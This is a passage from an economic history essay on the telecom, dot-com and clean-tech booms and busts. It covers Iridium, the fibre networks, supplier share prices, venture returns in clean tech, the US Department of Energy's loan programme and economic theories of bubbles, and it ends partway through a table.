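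The new owners then replaced Motorola with Boeing as the satellites' operator, which cut the operating cost from $45 million a month to $3.5 million. The number of customers needed to break even fell from a million to 60,000. Engineers also found ways to reduce wear on the satellites' least reliable parts, so the satellites were expected to last until 2014 instead of 2005.

Meanwhile the old company's creditors sued Motorola to recover the $3.45 billion that Iridium had paid it. They had to prove that Iridium was already insolvent when it made the payments, according to The American Lawyer (2007). The judge ruled against them, partly because investors were still pricing Iridium as a healthy company at the time.

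Iridium is now worth more than it cost to build. In 2026 the rocket company Rocket Lab agreed to buy it at an enterprise value of about $8 billion, and the deal is expected to close in mid-2027, according to Davis Polk's *Iridium Communications $8 billion sale to Rocket Lab*. Shareholders approved it in September with 99.6% of votes cast in favour, but regulators still had to agree (Nordqvist, 2026, *Iridium shareholders approve Rocket Lab takeover*). Iridium's value does not come from the original satellites, which the company replaced between 2017 and 2019 for an estimated $3 billion. The $25 million bought a working service and a committed customer, which gave the owners time to build a business that could finance new satellites.

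### Cheap networks that stayed cheap

Global Crossing and Iridium are famous partly because they recovered. Caslon lists others, most of which sold at lower prices. A transatlantic cable that cost the Canadian company 360networks $850 million sold for $18 million. When the European carrier KPNQwest broke up in 2002, part of its network with a notional value of $1.3 billion sold for about $50 million.

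Networks that reached customers directly seem to have done better. Metromedia Fiber Network, which sold high-capacity lines to large companies, went bankrupt in 2002 and emerged from bankruptcy a year later as AboveNet. In 2011 it made $72 million on revenue of $472 million, and the following year another network company, Zayo, bought it for $2.2 billion. A line into an office building has few competitors, compared with perhaps twenty for a line between two big cities in 2002. But the evidence is limited to a few cases, and most failed networks have no later sale price to compare.

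### The suppliers' shares

Cisco, Intel, the glass and fibre maker Corning and the graphics-chip maker Nvidia all avoided bankruptcy in the crash, but their shares fell by 82–99%. The table gives approximate closing prices, adjusted for later share splits.

| Company | Peak | Low, October 2002 | Fall | Back at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | $80, March 2000 | $8.60 | 89% | December 2025 |
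| Intel | $75, August 2000 | $13 | 82% | Not by the end of 2025 |
| Corning | $113, September 2000 | $1.10 | 99% | Not by the end of 2025 |
| Nvidia | $0.60, January 2002 | $0.06 | 90% | Around the end of 2006 |

Cisco is the clearest example of how a sound business can be a bad purchase. It earned about 36 cents a share in its 2000 financial year and $2.55 in 2025, a sevenfold rise. Its shares traded at $80 at their peak in 2000 and again in late 2025, but that price was about 220 times the year's earnings in 2000 and about 31 times in 2025. The fall in the multiple cancelled the whole rise in earnings. A buyer at the peak received some dividends, but US consumer prices had nearly doubled by late 2025, so $80 bought only about half as much. Someone who bought at the low in October 2002 had by then made more than nine times their money, before dividends.

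Corning's business was hit harder. Its sales more than halved between 2000 and 2002 because carriers stopped buying fibre, and it recovered largely by making glass for flat screens. Intel continued to dominate computer processors for years after the crash, so at first its shareholders lost money mainly because they had paid too much for the shares. Its business weakened later, as it lost its manufacturing lead to TSMC, and at the end of 2025 its shares were worth about half their August 2000 price.

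Nvidia had sold hardly anything to the telecom builders, and its shares peaked almost two years after Cisco's. Its sales grew by about 40% in the financial year that covered most of 2002, but its share price fell by about 90% as an accounting inquiry added to investors' general pessimism. In October 2002, an investor could not have told from share prices which of these four companies would one day be worth more than the other three together. Nvidia's shares recovered early, but they lost about 85% again between late 2007 and late 2008.

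### Amazon and Google

Amazon's shares fell about 94% between December 1999 and the autumn of 2001, more than Cisco's did. The company survived partly because it completed its last big borrowing in February 2000, weeks before the Nasdaq peaked. It raised about $680 million by selling European investors convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares. That June, Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, warned that Amazon could run out of cash.

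Amazon lost $1.4 billion in 2000, but much of this was write-downs of earlier investments and acquisitions. Its operations used about $130 million of cash that year and $120 million the next. At the end of 2000 it had $1.1 billion in cash and securities, but without the bonds it would have had about $400 million. That might have covered the cash its operations were using, but a reserve that small could well have frightened suppliers into demanding faster payment, and Amazon relied on collecting from customers before it paid for the goods. Sales grew from $2.8 billion in 2000 to $5.3 billion in 2003, when it made its first annual profit. Its shares did not regain their 1999 peak until late 2009.

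Google was private and much smaller. Two venture firms invested $25 million in June 1999, and the company began selling advertising next to search results before funding became hard to raise. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001, its first profitable year, to about $440 million in 2002 and $1.5 billion in 2003.

Cheap bandwidth mattered less to the survivors in those years than the usual story suggests, at least in Amazon's case. In 2002 Amazon spent about three-quarters of its revenue on goods and shipping and only 5% to 6% on technology and content, including bandwidth, so even free bandwidth would not have decided whether the company survived.

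Google, which depended more on computers and connections, gained from the weakness of the firms that housed its servers. In 1999 it kept them in a building run by Exodus, then the largest web-hosting company. Exodus was worth about $32 billion in 2000 and went bankrupt in late 2001, while Google was reporting its first profits. Cheap bandwidth probably mattered most to later services that moved far more data per customer, such as YouTube, which started in 2005, and Netflix's streaming service, which started in 2007.

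### How many dot-coms lived

In *Was There Too Little Entry During the Dot Com Era?* (2007), Brent Goldfarb, David Kirsch and David Miller studied internet companies more typical than Amazon and Google. They used an archive of business plans to study more than 1,100 young internet companies that had asked one venture firm for money, and traced which were still operating. Lists of companies that had raised money or gone public would have left out most of the small ones.

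About 48% of the companies Goldfarb and colleagues studied were still in business after five years, a survival rate as good as or better than in other young industries. A company's chance of surviving did not depend on whether it had obtained venture money. Their explanation is that investors believed companies had to grow as fast as possible to dominate a market, so they gave large sums to a few and ignored many modest businesses that could have survived on less.

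The sample comes from companies that approached a single investor, so it misses those that never looked for venture capital. Survival is also a weak measure of success, since a shop with five employees counts the same as Amazon, and a company can last for years without returning anything to its backers. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the dot-coms were nearly all worthless. It is consistent with the venture funds' poor returns, because most of the funds' money went into the few companies that tried to grow fastest.

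### Did the bubble leave useful infrastructure?

People often defend booms by arguing that investors lose their money but everyone else keeps the equipment, and they now make the same argument about AI. *What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026) suggests that a crash like the fibre bust could let utilities and infrastructure funds buy assets cheaply.

There is good evidence that the boom's fibre remained useful after the crash. The price of a Los Angeles–New York link had fallen by almost 90% in two years, and customers kept the benefit. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, a survey of AI's wider effects, notes that demand for digital communication kept growing after the crash and that the boom's networks became part of the later internet. The survey also cites a 2011 study by Hogendorn, who found less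 excessive entry than the headline counts implied. Carriers had swapped and leased strands on each other's routes, and a count of networks treats a leased route as if the company had built its own.

Good cable also lasts. FLAG Atlantic-1 opened between New York, Britain and France in June 2001, with an initial capacity of 1.2 terabits (trillions of bits) a second on each segment, according to the FCC's *Actions Taken Under Submarine Cable Landing License Act* (2026). The whole system's design capacity is now 61.2 terabits a second, at least 17 times the original capacity, because newer equipment at the ends can send far more light signals through the same glass. The cable has had several owners, and its new licence runs to 2051.

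The main objection is the time demand took to catch up. On Odlyzko's figures, the potential capacity of American long-distance fibre had grown 500-fold by the end of 2001 and demand only fourfold, so capacity had outgrown demand by a factor of 125. If demand then doubled every year, it would have taken seven years to catch up. At 50% a year, which is closer to the pace of the later 2000s, it would have taken twelve. At 8% interest, an investment has to return $1.71 per dollar after seven years and $2.52 after twelve. Less money was wasted than the factor of 125 suggests, because much of the potential capacity cost nothing until a carrier bought the lasers, but the trenches and cables had already been paid for.

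Without the boom, the internet would still have had enough capacity for some years. The fibre in the ground in 1997, fitted with the lasers available by 2001, could have carried between five and 25 times the demand of 2001. With demand doubling every year, that would have lasted until between 2004 and 2006, and longer if lasers had kept improving. Most of the new trenches were therefore dug before they were needed. Those on busy routes eventually became useful, but on other routes the capacity was never needed, as Atlantic Crossing-1's almost empty German and Dutch segments show.

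Equipment with a short life fared much worse. Iridium's data service was out of date when it launched, sending only 2.4 kilobits a second when an ordinary dial-up modem managed 56. Cisco scrapped parts it had never used. A switch or laser that has sat in a warehouse for seven years is a poor buy, because a new one does far more for the same price.

The bust also stopped investment and research that would have been useful. By 2002 telecom investment was less than half its 2000 level. Lucent had inherited Bell Labs, where much of the basic technology of telecommunications began, and it cut its research budget by more than half between 2001 and 2003. It's impossible to say what the lost research would have produced, but any fair account of what the boom left behind has to subtract it, and arguments based only on the cables leave it out.

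The old transatlantic cables eventually could not meet demand, and by then some of the companies that had once rented cheap capacity could pay for their own cables. The FCC's 2026 notice lists about a dozen North Atlantic competitors to FLAG Atlantic-1. They include the older Atlantic Crossing-1, but also Google's Dunant and Grace Hopper, and Marea, which Microsoft and Facebook built with a Spanish partner.

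## The clean-tech boom and bust, 2004–2013, and what outlived it

A few years after the dot-com crash, venture firms began to invest heavily in clean energy technology, or clean tech, which includes solar panels, batteries, biofuels, electric cars and software that saves power. They invested $1.75 billion in 2006, more than $5 billion in 2008 and about $2 billion in 2013, according to Gaddy and colleagues. The number of new clean-tech companies fell from 75 in 2007 to 24 in 2013.

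These sums are small compared with those of the telecom boom, when listed American companies invested $121 billion in a single year. But the telecom builders mostly bought equipment that already worked, while clean-tech start-ups were often trying to invent a product and build the factory for it at the same time, with money from funds used to investing in software.

### Why venture funds moved into energy

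Clean-energy companies compete with fossil fuels, so more of their products become worth buying when oil or gas prices rise. A biofuel that costs $3 a gallon to make loses money when petrol sells for $2 but earns a good profit at $4. American petrol prices roughly quadrupled between 1998 and 2008, and higher natural gas prices pushed up electricity prices by 38% between 2002 and 2008. Goldman Sachs forecast that oil would settle at $200 a barrel.

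Governments added subsidies. Congress passed tax credits for wind and solar power in 2005, Germany offered generous incentives throughout the 2000s, and the American stimulus programme of 2009–2011 provided more than $100 billion for clean energy.

Stock listings seemed to confirm that clean technology could make money. Three solar companies, Q-Cells of Germany, SunPower of the United States and Suntech of China, went public in late 2005 at valuations above $100 million. First Solar, an American panel maker, had a billion-dollar flotation a year later. In 2007 John Doerr, a partner at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, told an audience that green technology was "bigger than the Internet". Venture firms hired energy specialists and set up dedicated funds. They could also point to start-ups in chips and medicine that had turned laboratory science into profit.

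### What first-round investors got back

Gaddy and colleagues judged the boom by how investors fared in Series A, a company's first large funding round. They used Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, to find Series A rounds between 2006 and 2011 in clean tech, software and medicine, and followed the companies until the end of 2014. They counted a company as a success if its sale or flotation returned at least what the Series A investors had put in.

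Investors had put similar sums into all three kinds of company at similar ages. Yet more than 90% of the clean-tech companies funded after 2007 failed to return the money invested in their first round, the worst record of the three. That rate was high but not extraordinary, since venture investors expect 80–90% of their early bets to fail. The bigger problem was that the successes returned too little to cover the losses. Gaddy and colleagues estimate that venture firms invested over $25 billion in clean tech from 2006 to 2011 and lost more than half of it.

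Returns varied enormously with the kind of company.

| Type of clean-tech company | Returned per $1 of first-round money |
|---|---|
| New materials, chemicals and manufacturing processes | about 17 cents |
| Hardware integration (new combinations of existing parts) | 5 cents |
| Deployment finance (raising money for solar farms and similar projects) | 25 cents |
| Other, such as efficiency consultants and waste processing | 20 cents |
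| Software, including devices that depend on it | about $3.50 |

First-round investors lost more than $600 million on materials companies. At the rate in the table, they had invested at least $720 million. They also lost $500 million of the about $525 million they invested in hardware integration.

The results for biofuels look better than they should, because the study values a company at its flotation price. It therefore records gains for early backers even when people who bought the shares on the stock market took the losses. Amyris, which designs microbes that turn sugar cane into diesel, first sold shares to the public at more than $17, and by 2016 they had lost over 90% of their value. KiOR, which made fuel from plant waste, was once worth $1.6 billion and spent more than $600 million before it went bankrupt in 2014, according to Bessemer Venture Partners' *Eight lessons from the first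 climate tech boom and bust*.

Gaddy and colleagues also asked how an investor with perfect foresight would have done. The ten best software companies would have returned 11.6 times the first-round money, the ten best clean-tech companies 8.6 times, and the ten best medical companies 4.2 times. They conclude that even clairvoyant venture capitalists would have avoided clean tech. That is true of the fund managers, who take a share of profits in dollars and would have earned about 20% less from clean tech than from medicine, where the winning companies were larger. The outside investors who supplied the money would have got back about twice as much per dollar from clean tech as from medicine, though clean tech had very few excellent companies.

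### Four obstacles to backing new science

A venture fund limits its risk by paying in instalments and stopping when a company misses its targets. This works well in software, where a small team can find out cheaply whether customers want a product. A company with a new kind of solar cell has to build a factory to find out whether it can make millions of them at a low price. Gaddy and colleagues estimate that investors spent hundreds of millions of dollars before they learned whether a clean-tech investment could succeed, about ten times the cost of an equivalent experiment in software.

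They give four reasons why companies built on new science suited venture funds badly. The science took longer to get right than the three to five years that funds like to wait. Scaling up was expensive, and companies often raised hundreds of millions of dollars for factories while still developing the technology. The products were commodities, with solar panels competing against other panels and biofuel against petrol, so margins were too thin to pay for research as well as production. Finally, few large companies wanted to buy the start-ups, because utilities and industrial groups avoided risky young businesses and would not pay extra for future growth.

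Medical start-ups also need years of work and a lot of capital, so slow development and costly factories cannot be the whole explanation. Gaddy and colleagues attribute most of the difference to buyers. A drug company will often buy a start-up whose drug has passed an important trial but is not yet approved, so early investors can cash out before the expensive stage. Energy companies, by contrast, were pulling back from clean energy. Shell announced in 2009 that it would stop investing in wind and solar, and BP left the solar business in 2011.

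The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the reasoning behind it. About 6% of the medical start-ups found a buyer on good terms, compared with fewer than 4% of the clean-tech ones. A Council on Foreign Relations article about the study rounds this up to "twice as likely". A gap of two or three companies in a hundred can matter a great deal to a venture fund, but it could be partly chance.

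### How the assumptions affect the results

Start-ups rarely disclose who owns what, so Gaddy and colleagues assumed that first-round investors held 12% of a company when it was sold or listed. They also tried 8% and 16%. If a company raises $10 million in its first round and later sells for $200 million, a 12% stake brings in $24 million, or 2.4 times the investment. That is a return of 19% a year if the sale comes after five years and 9% if it comes after ten. An 8% stake would bring in 1.6 times the investment, and a 16% stake 3.2 times.

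On the 12% assumption, a company has to sell for more than eight times its first round to count as a success. This ignores liquidation preferences. Suppose first-round investors put in $10 million, later investors put in another $30 million with the right to be repaid first, and the company sells for $60 million. The study would credit the first-round investors with $7.2 million and record a failure, but an ordinary preference would give them their full $10 million. When the sale price is secret, the study assumes that investors broke even, which tends to overstate returns because companies usually advertise good prices and keep quiet about bad ones. Neither assumption can have changed the overall result much, because most of the companies never found a buyer.

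The treatment of companies with no recorded outcome matters far more. About 90% of the companies in the data had not closed, been sold or gone public by the end of 2014. Gaddy and colleagues left out those that had raised money in the previous three years, because their fate was still open, and counted the rest as worthless. They justify this by noting that 80% of the companies that returned the first-round money had never gone more than three years without new funding. About a fifth of these successes had, so the rule would have written some of them off too early. That share could be higher in clean tech, where development is slow. The rule is still reasonable for a ten-year fund, which gains little from a company that succeeds in year fifteen.

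Clean-tech investments made in 2010 returned 45% a year, but only because they include Nest, a maker of thermostats that learn when to heat a house, which Google bought for $3.2 billion in 2014. If Nest is counted as a software company, the 2010 return drops to −23%. The $3.50 returned per dollar invested in clean-tech software must also depend heavily on Nest. Because one company can change a year's return this much, the study's failure rates are more reliable than its returns for any one year.

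The study's window also leaves out the boom's biggest winner, the electric car maker Tesla, which raised $7.5 million in its first round in 2004 and went public in 2010 at a value of $1.6 billion. A 12% stake would have been worth $192 million at that price, or 26 times the investment. Even with Tesla included, the hardware companies would have returned only about 41 cents on the dollar, up from 5 cents.

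The estimate that investors lost more than half of the $25 billion is less certain than the comparison between types. First-round investors supplied only a small part of that money. According to an article by Gaddy for the Clean Energy Trust, an investor in clean-energy start-ups, first rounds made up $123 million of the $1.75 billion in total venture investment in 2006 and nearly $1 billion of the more than $5 billion in 2008. Later investors pay more for their shares but often have the right to be repaid first, so they may have lost a larger or smaller share of their money than first-round investors did.

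### Cheap panels, cheap gas and tight credit

The bust also had causes outside the companies, most visibly a glut of solar panels. In 2008 purified silicon, the main material in ordinary panels, cost more than $400 a kilogram, so a start-up that could do without it seemed to have a great advantage. The high price led companies to build new silicon plants, and Chinese manufacturers, with credit from state-owned banks, built panel factories faster than demand grew. By the end of 2011 silicon cost about $30 a kilogram, and the price of a panel had dropped from about $4 per watt of capacity to about $1. Few of the start-ups, which had planned to beat the 2008 panel price, could match the new one.

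Shale drilling did similar damage to US electricity sellers by making natural gas cheap, since gas sets the price of power in much of the country. In *Can venture capital ever propel cleantech?*, an interview with the business site Trellis, Gaddy described shale gas and cheap Chinese panels as the energy industry's response to high prices. Those prices had attracted venture money, but they also attracted competitors with more capital and better-proven technology.

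The 2008 financial crisis made it harder to borrow for factories just as many start-ups needed to build them. Federal money replaced some of the missing credit, though, and the crisis also affected medical companies.

Gaddy and colleagues accept that these shocks mattered but argue that most of the companies would have failed anyway, since some types did so much worse than others. Their deployment finance results support this. Companies that build solar farms buy panels, so the glut should have helped them, yet they returned only 25 cents on the dollar. KiOR's failure also fits their argument, because it went bankrupt after oil had mostly cost around $100 a barrel for more than three years, close to what the boom's investors had hoped for.

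The glut and the commodity problem are hard to separate, because a fall in a product's price can only destroy companies that sell something interchangeable with it. An investor in 2007 could have known that a panel maker had no protection against a collapse in panel prices, though not when one would come.

### Was demand too weak?

Van den Heuvel and Popp (2022) favor weak demand as the explanation in *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*. The main benefit of clean power is less pollution, which everyone shares, so buyers have little reason to pay extra unless the government makes polluting expensive. Demand therefore depended on climate policy, which disappointed investors in 2009 and 2010. Their Crunchbase data cover almost 150,000 American start-ups founded between 2000 and 2020 and run six years beyond the data of Gaddy and colleagues, which gave slow companies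 more time to succeed.

They first checked whether high capital needs were to blame. Energy software companies that were eventually sold or listed had raised an average of $50 million after their first round, about the same as other software and IT companies. Other clean-energy companies had raised $94 million and biotech companies $80 million. If cost were the main problem, energy software should have kept doing well, but companies that got their first round after about 2013 were as unlikely to find a buyer as the rest of clean energy. Biotech needed almost as much money as clean-energy hardware but did much better.

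Van den Heuvel and Popp next tested whether a shortage of venture money had kept good companies from growing. If it had, the few clean-energy companies that got venture funding should have been exceptionally good. Among software and IT companies, those with venture backing were 39 percentage points more likely to be sold or listed than those without. The gap was 28 points in biotech and only 11 points for clean-energy companies outside software, and it almost disappeared for those founded after 2009. They conclude that investors were not leaving good companies unfunded. A small gap could equally mean that investors couldn't tell which energy companies were good, which would be unsurprising for funds whose experience was in software.

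Their most inventive test uses an American by-election. In January 2010 Scott Brown, a Republican, unexpectedly won the Senate seat of the late Ted Kennedy, which left the Democrats without the votes they needed to pass a national limit on carbon emissions. The result lowered expected demand for clean energy and had no obvious effect on software. Clean energy's share of first rounds fell from 4.9% in the nine months before the election to 3.7% in the nine months after it. The clean-energy companies that raised money shortly before the vote also did worse later, as one would expect if investors had been less selective while they hoped for a climate law.

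The test is clever but covers only 34 clean-energy companies, so the drop from 4.9% to 3.7% amounts to perhaps five companies. Eleven of the 34 were later sold or listed, and the price is public for only three. Companies funded in the six months before the election were 42 percentage points less likely to raise another round than those funded in the six months after, but with a nine-month window the difference is 25 points and could be chance. The test also shows only that expected demand affected investors' choices in 2010, not why companies funded in 2006 and 2007 failed.

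Solar power is the main difficulty for the theory that weak demand caused the bust. The world installed more than five times as much solar capacity in 2013 as in 2008, yet most of the start-ups that made panels failed during those years. Demand was growing fast, but at prices they could not meet. Weak demand is a more convincing explanation for products that relied on a carbon price, such as advanced biofuels.

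Like Gaddy and colleagues, Van den Heuvel and Popp also argue that clean-energy companies could not stop rivals from copying their success. Of the companies that raised a first round, 1.6% of those in clean energy returned at least ten times the money, compared with 2.1% in software and IT and 2.6% in biotech. The difference was wider at the very top, where the best clean-energy investment, the software company Opower, returned 56 times the first-round money, while 36 software and IT companies returned more than 100 times.

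### Three failures and two survivors

Solyndra, founded in California in 2005, made solar panels out of glass tubes coated with a silicon-free film. It raised more than $1 billion from private investors and the government, but its panels always cost more to make than they sold for. It went bankrupt in September 2011. The disk-drive maker Seagate later paid about $90 million for Solyndra's new factory building. The factory project had cost about $733 million, including specialised machines that had few other uses.

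A123 Systems made lithium-ion batteries with technology from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It raised almost $400 million when it went public in 2009 and won a federal grant of $249 million. Demand for electric cars grew more slowly than the company had planned for, and in 2012 it had to replace faulty batteries in cars made by Fisker, one of its main customers. It filed for bankruptcy that October. Wanxiang, a Chinese maker of car parts, bought most of the business for about $257 million and bought what was left of Fisker in 2014.

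Better Place raised nearly $1 billion to build a network where drivers could charge electric cars or swap an empty battery for a full one. The network needed many owners of suitable cars to be useful, but few people wanted those cars before it existed. The company went bankrupt in 2013, and its receivers sold the remaining assets for about $450,000.

First Solar also used a thin film, but a different one that it could produce cheaply. An investment firm belonging to the Walton family, heirs to the Walmart fortune, had bought the business in 1999 and paid for years of development before it went public in 2006. By the end of 2008 First Solar was making panels for less than $1 a watt, so it could survive at the prices that ruined Solyndra. But its shares fell by more than 95% between 2008 and 2012, and at the end of 2025 they were still below their 2008 peak.

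Buyers could tell Tesla's cars apart from its rivals', and other carmakers helped the company. Daimler bought a stake in 2009, and in 2010 Toyota invested $50 million and sold Tesla a closed factory in California for $42 million, a small fraction of the cost of building one. But Tesla had nearly run out of money in December 2008, before that help arrived. A slightly worse month could have made it fail too, so its success is weak evidence that investors could have picked the survivors in advance.

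### The government's loans

The US Department of Energy lent to several of these companies and to many power plants. By September 2025 it had paid out $49.0 billion in loans, and borrowers had repaid $17.3 billion of principal and $6.2 billion of interest, according to the department's *Portfolio* page. Losses came to $1.03 billion, or 2.1% of the money paid out, and Solyndra accounts for about half of them.

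Tesla repaid its $465 million loan in May 2013, nine years early, according to *Tesla Automotive Repaid $465 Million Government Loan* (2013). The government's rights to buy Tesla shares cheaply lapsed when the company repaid. A lender earns only interest, so a loan to a company that succeeds like Tesla cannot make up for a loan to one that fails like Solyndra in the way a shareholding could.

The programme did well anyway because most of its money went to projects that were much safer than start-ups. These included 19 wind, solar and geothermal power plants, which could sell electricity as soon as they opened. The department was also entitled to repayment before shareholders. The low loss rate is therefore a poor guide to how the government would have done as a venture investor.

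By November 2014 interest payments of $810 million had overtaken losses of about $780 million, according to Breaking Energy's *Energy Department's Loan Portfolio Continues Strong Performance While Deploying Innovation* (2014). The interest figure does not subtract what the Treasury paid to borrow the money, although supporters of the programme often call the excess over losses a profit. If the Treasury borrowed at 3% and the department lent at 3.5%, six-sevenths of the interest would only cover the Treasury's borrowing cost. At those hypothetical rates, the $6.2 billion of interest to 2025 would leave about $0.9 billion, slightly less than the losses. Congress had set money aside for losses from the beginning because it wanted the department to back technologies that no one had yet used at commercial scale.

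New lending also makes the loss rate look lower than it did. The Department of Energy's *Accelerating Portfolio Growth* report shows that the department had paid out $33.3 billion by September 2023, and losses were then 3.1% of that. Nearly a third of all the money has been paid out since, and loans that young have had little time to fail. The report also shows that a loss can take years to appear in a lender's accounts. Total write-offs rose from $272 million in 2016 to $806 million in 2017, an increase almost exactly the size of the loan to Solyndra, which had gone bankrupt about six years earlier.

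### Who got the benefit

Electricity from large solar farms cost about 90% less in 2023 than in 2010, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures cited in *Climate VC fundraising is on track for its worst year since 2015* (Rozmaryn, 2026). The price of electric-car battery packs fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to about $115 in 2024. The investors of 2007 were right that clean energy would become cheap and that the market would be enormous. Rhodium Group's *Clean Investment Monitor* (2026) puts worldwide investment in clean power, transport, factories and low-carbon industry at nearly $2 trillion in 2025.

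Buyers of electricity, panels and cars got most of the benefit, and large Chinese manufacturers won most of the market. China now makes more than four-fifths of the world's solar panels, and CATL, founded there in 2011, became the largest maker of car batteries. These companies grew mainly by making ordinary silicon panels and lithium-ion batteries in ever greater quantities. The start-ups' new materials contributed little to the fall in prices.

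Market share did not bring steady profits. Four solar companies excited investors when they went public in 2005 and 2006. Q-Cells went bankrupt in 2012, Suntech's main Chinese subsidiary in 2013 and SunPower in 2024, while First Solar avoided bankruptcy. The largest Chinese panel makers built too much capacity again in the early 2020s and reported heavy losses in 2024. This resembles Nordhaus's finding that producers generally keep only a few per cent of the benefit of their innovations.

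A few venture investors say they did well. Doerr told a conference that Kleiner Perkins had turned $1 billion of clean-tech investments into $3 billion, according to Cipher News' *Looking back to move ahead*, which names Nest and the solar-equipment maker Enphase among the winners. Vinod Khosla, another clean-tech investor, denied at the same event that the boom had been a bust for those who did it properly. Both had reason to defend their record, and the returns depend heavily on when the investments are valued. Enphase's shares traded at around $1 in 2017, above $300 at their 2022 peak and at about a tenth of that in late 2025.

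Other gains went to the buyers of the start-ups. Foundation Capital, a venture firm that invested in the sector, counts NEXTracker among the successes in its *Letter from Sandhill Road*. NEXTracker makes the frames that turn solar panels to follow the sun. The manufacturer Flextronics bought it for $330 million in 2015, and investors valued it at about $3.5 billion when it went public in 2023. The letter also concedes that most clean-tech venture funds and start-ups had left "smoking craters".

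### Climate tech in the 2020s

Venture investors returned to the sector, now called climate tech, around 2020. By the end of 2025 they had invested more than $250 billion since 2020, about ten times the total for 2006–2011, according to Sightline Climate's *Climate tech investment up 8% in 2025* (2026). PitchBook, which tracks private investment, counts somewhat differently. Its *Climate Tech VC Trends* (MacDonagh, 2026) shows a peak in 2021 and a slight fall in 2025, to $42.2 billion.

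Data centres have since changed where climate-tech investment goes. Investment in the first half of 2026 reached $26.1 billion, 55% more than a year earlier, according to CTVC's *H1'26 climate tech funding up 55% to $26bn, thanks to data centers* (2026). About a third of it went to developers of data centres that run on low-carbon power, including $4.5 billion to DayOne and $2 billion to Nscale. Without them, the total would have been about $17 billion, almost the same as a year earlier. The number of deals fell by 25%, to its lowest in five years. Companies that capture or remove carbon raised 61% less.

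Some energy companies have benefited from the same demand. Fervo, which drills for geothermal heat, raised $1.9 billion when it went public in 2026, and X-Energy, which designs small nuclear reactors, raised $1 billion. Rozmaryn gives $2.2 billion for Fervo, probably because the banks used their usual option to sell 15% more shares. At a New York event reported in Heatmap News' *How AI Split Climate Tech in Two* (2026), the interviewer suggested that these IPOs reflected cloud companies' need for power more than enthusiasm for clean energy. The investor Gabriel Kra replied that the whole economy depended on the same companies.

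Cloud companies, the new customers, will sign long contracts for power that is available day and night, so geothermal and nuclear companies need not compete with the cheapest electricity on the grid, which was a problem in the earlier boom. But this leaves the sector reliant on a single source of growth. CTVC warned in *$40.5bn and 8% uptick as power demand drives ’25 investment* that if demand from AI weakens, there is "no obvious replacement waiting behind it".

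It is too early to know what the funds of the 2020s will return. CTVC's *H1 2025 Climate Tech Investment* (2025) reported that in mid-2025, five to seven years into the cycle, their outside investors were still waiting for sales and cash. Sales and flotations then picked up, and Latitude Media's *How the 2026 climate tech market is shaping up so far* (2026) reported that the first half of 2026 was the busiest six months since 2021. Yet funds that specialise in climate are on course to raise less than $1 billion in 2026, down from more than $10 billion in 2021. Rozmaryn, who has worked with companies in the sector for years, sees this as a sign of success, since general technology investors and the stock market now finance the same companies. But the decline could also mean that the specialists' earlier funds paid back little.

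The largest failure so far, the bankruptcy of Northvolt in March 2025, looks much like the earlier ones. The Swedish company set out to make car batteries in Europe and raised about $15 billion in shares, loans and public money, but it struggled to produce usable batteries in volume. Chinese producers could already make more batteries than the world was buying. The Clean Investment Monitor's *Q3 2026 Update on Global Clean Technology Manufacturing* (2026) reports that worldwide investment in clean-tech factories fell to $31.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since late 2020, mainly because Chinese companies spent less on battery plants.

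## Theories of technology booms and how often they end in a bust

Investors lost a great deal of money on telecom and clean tech, and both technologies later became cheap and widespread. Economists have several explanations for such booms, with different implications for investors. If a crash is a normal stage in the spread of a technology, investors should expect one, but if prices rise because nobody can yet tell what the technology is worth, even a careful investor might not see the crash coming.

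### Perez's two phases

The economist Carlota Perez set out a well-known theory of technology booms in her 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. She counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s, from mechanised factories and canals to computers and telecommunications. Each has an installation phase, when investors pay for new companies and infrastructure, and a deployment phase, when the rest of the economy adopts the new technology.

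Installation begins when growth in older industries has slowed and investors look for new places to put the profits. Financiers back the new technology, and the large gains of the first ones attract others who know less about it. Builders put up far more infrastructure than customers need, share prices rise out of proportion to earnings, and the market crashes. Governments then write new rules for finance and industry, established companies replace speculators as the main investors, and users get cheap infrastructure that earlier investors paid for. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s came before the long mid-Victorian expansion, and the crash of 1929 came before the post-war spread of cars and household appliances.

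American fibre fits this sequence fairly well, since new owners bought the networks cheaply and internet services later filled them. The financial historians William Quinn and John Turner also see a use for speculation. In *The Bubble Triangle*, a chapter of their history of bubbles, they write that bubbles may fund projects that a fully efficient market would not fund as much.

Perez's theory is weak as a forecast, though. It rests on only five cases, which she chose knowing how they ended, and it has no fixed timetable. By her dating, the good years began about two years after the railway crash but more than a decade after the 1929 crash. When the 2008 financial crisis followed the dot-com crash, Perez argued that the two were halves of one "double bubble". She may be right, but the theory is hard to disprove if an unexpected crash can be counted as part of an expected one.

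The same looseness means the theory can't settle whether AI has started a sixth revolution or is a late product of the computer revolution. If it has started a new one, a crash lies ahead. If not, the crash that the theory requires has already happened, and today's spending belongs to the deployment phase. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a review of the evidence on AI shares, call analogies with earlier technology booms "useful but dangerous", partly because AI makes money differently from railways and dot-coms.

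### How rational investors can produce a boom and a crash

Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, finance professors at the University of Chicago, argue that the tendency of shares in new technologies to soar and then collapse does not show that investors were foolish. Their model in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) produces the same pattern even though everyone in it is well informed and sensible.

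The model relies on the fact that uncertainty about growth can make a share more valuable. The figures in an example from the investment firm PWL Capital fit a share that will pay a $1 dividend next year, when investors want a return of 11% a year. The formula that JDS Uniphase used for its long-run forecasts divides next year's cash by the discount rate (here 11%) minus the growth rate. It values the share at $20 if the dividend is certain to grow by 6% a year. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, the average is still 6%, but the share is worth $11 in one case and $100 in the other, or about $56 on average. A very high price can therefore be fair before anyone knows how profitable a technology will be.

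At first only a few small companies use a new technology. If it fails, an investor who also owns hundreds of other shares hardly notices, and therefore does not demand a higher return for that risk. As the results improve, the whole economy becomes more likely to adopt the technology, and a disappointment would then hurt nearly every company at once. Owning other shares no longer protects investors, so they demand a higher return, which means they pay less for the same expected earnings.

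The invented figures below use the same formula and the same $1 dividend.

| Stage | Expected growth | Return investors demand | Share price |
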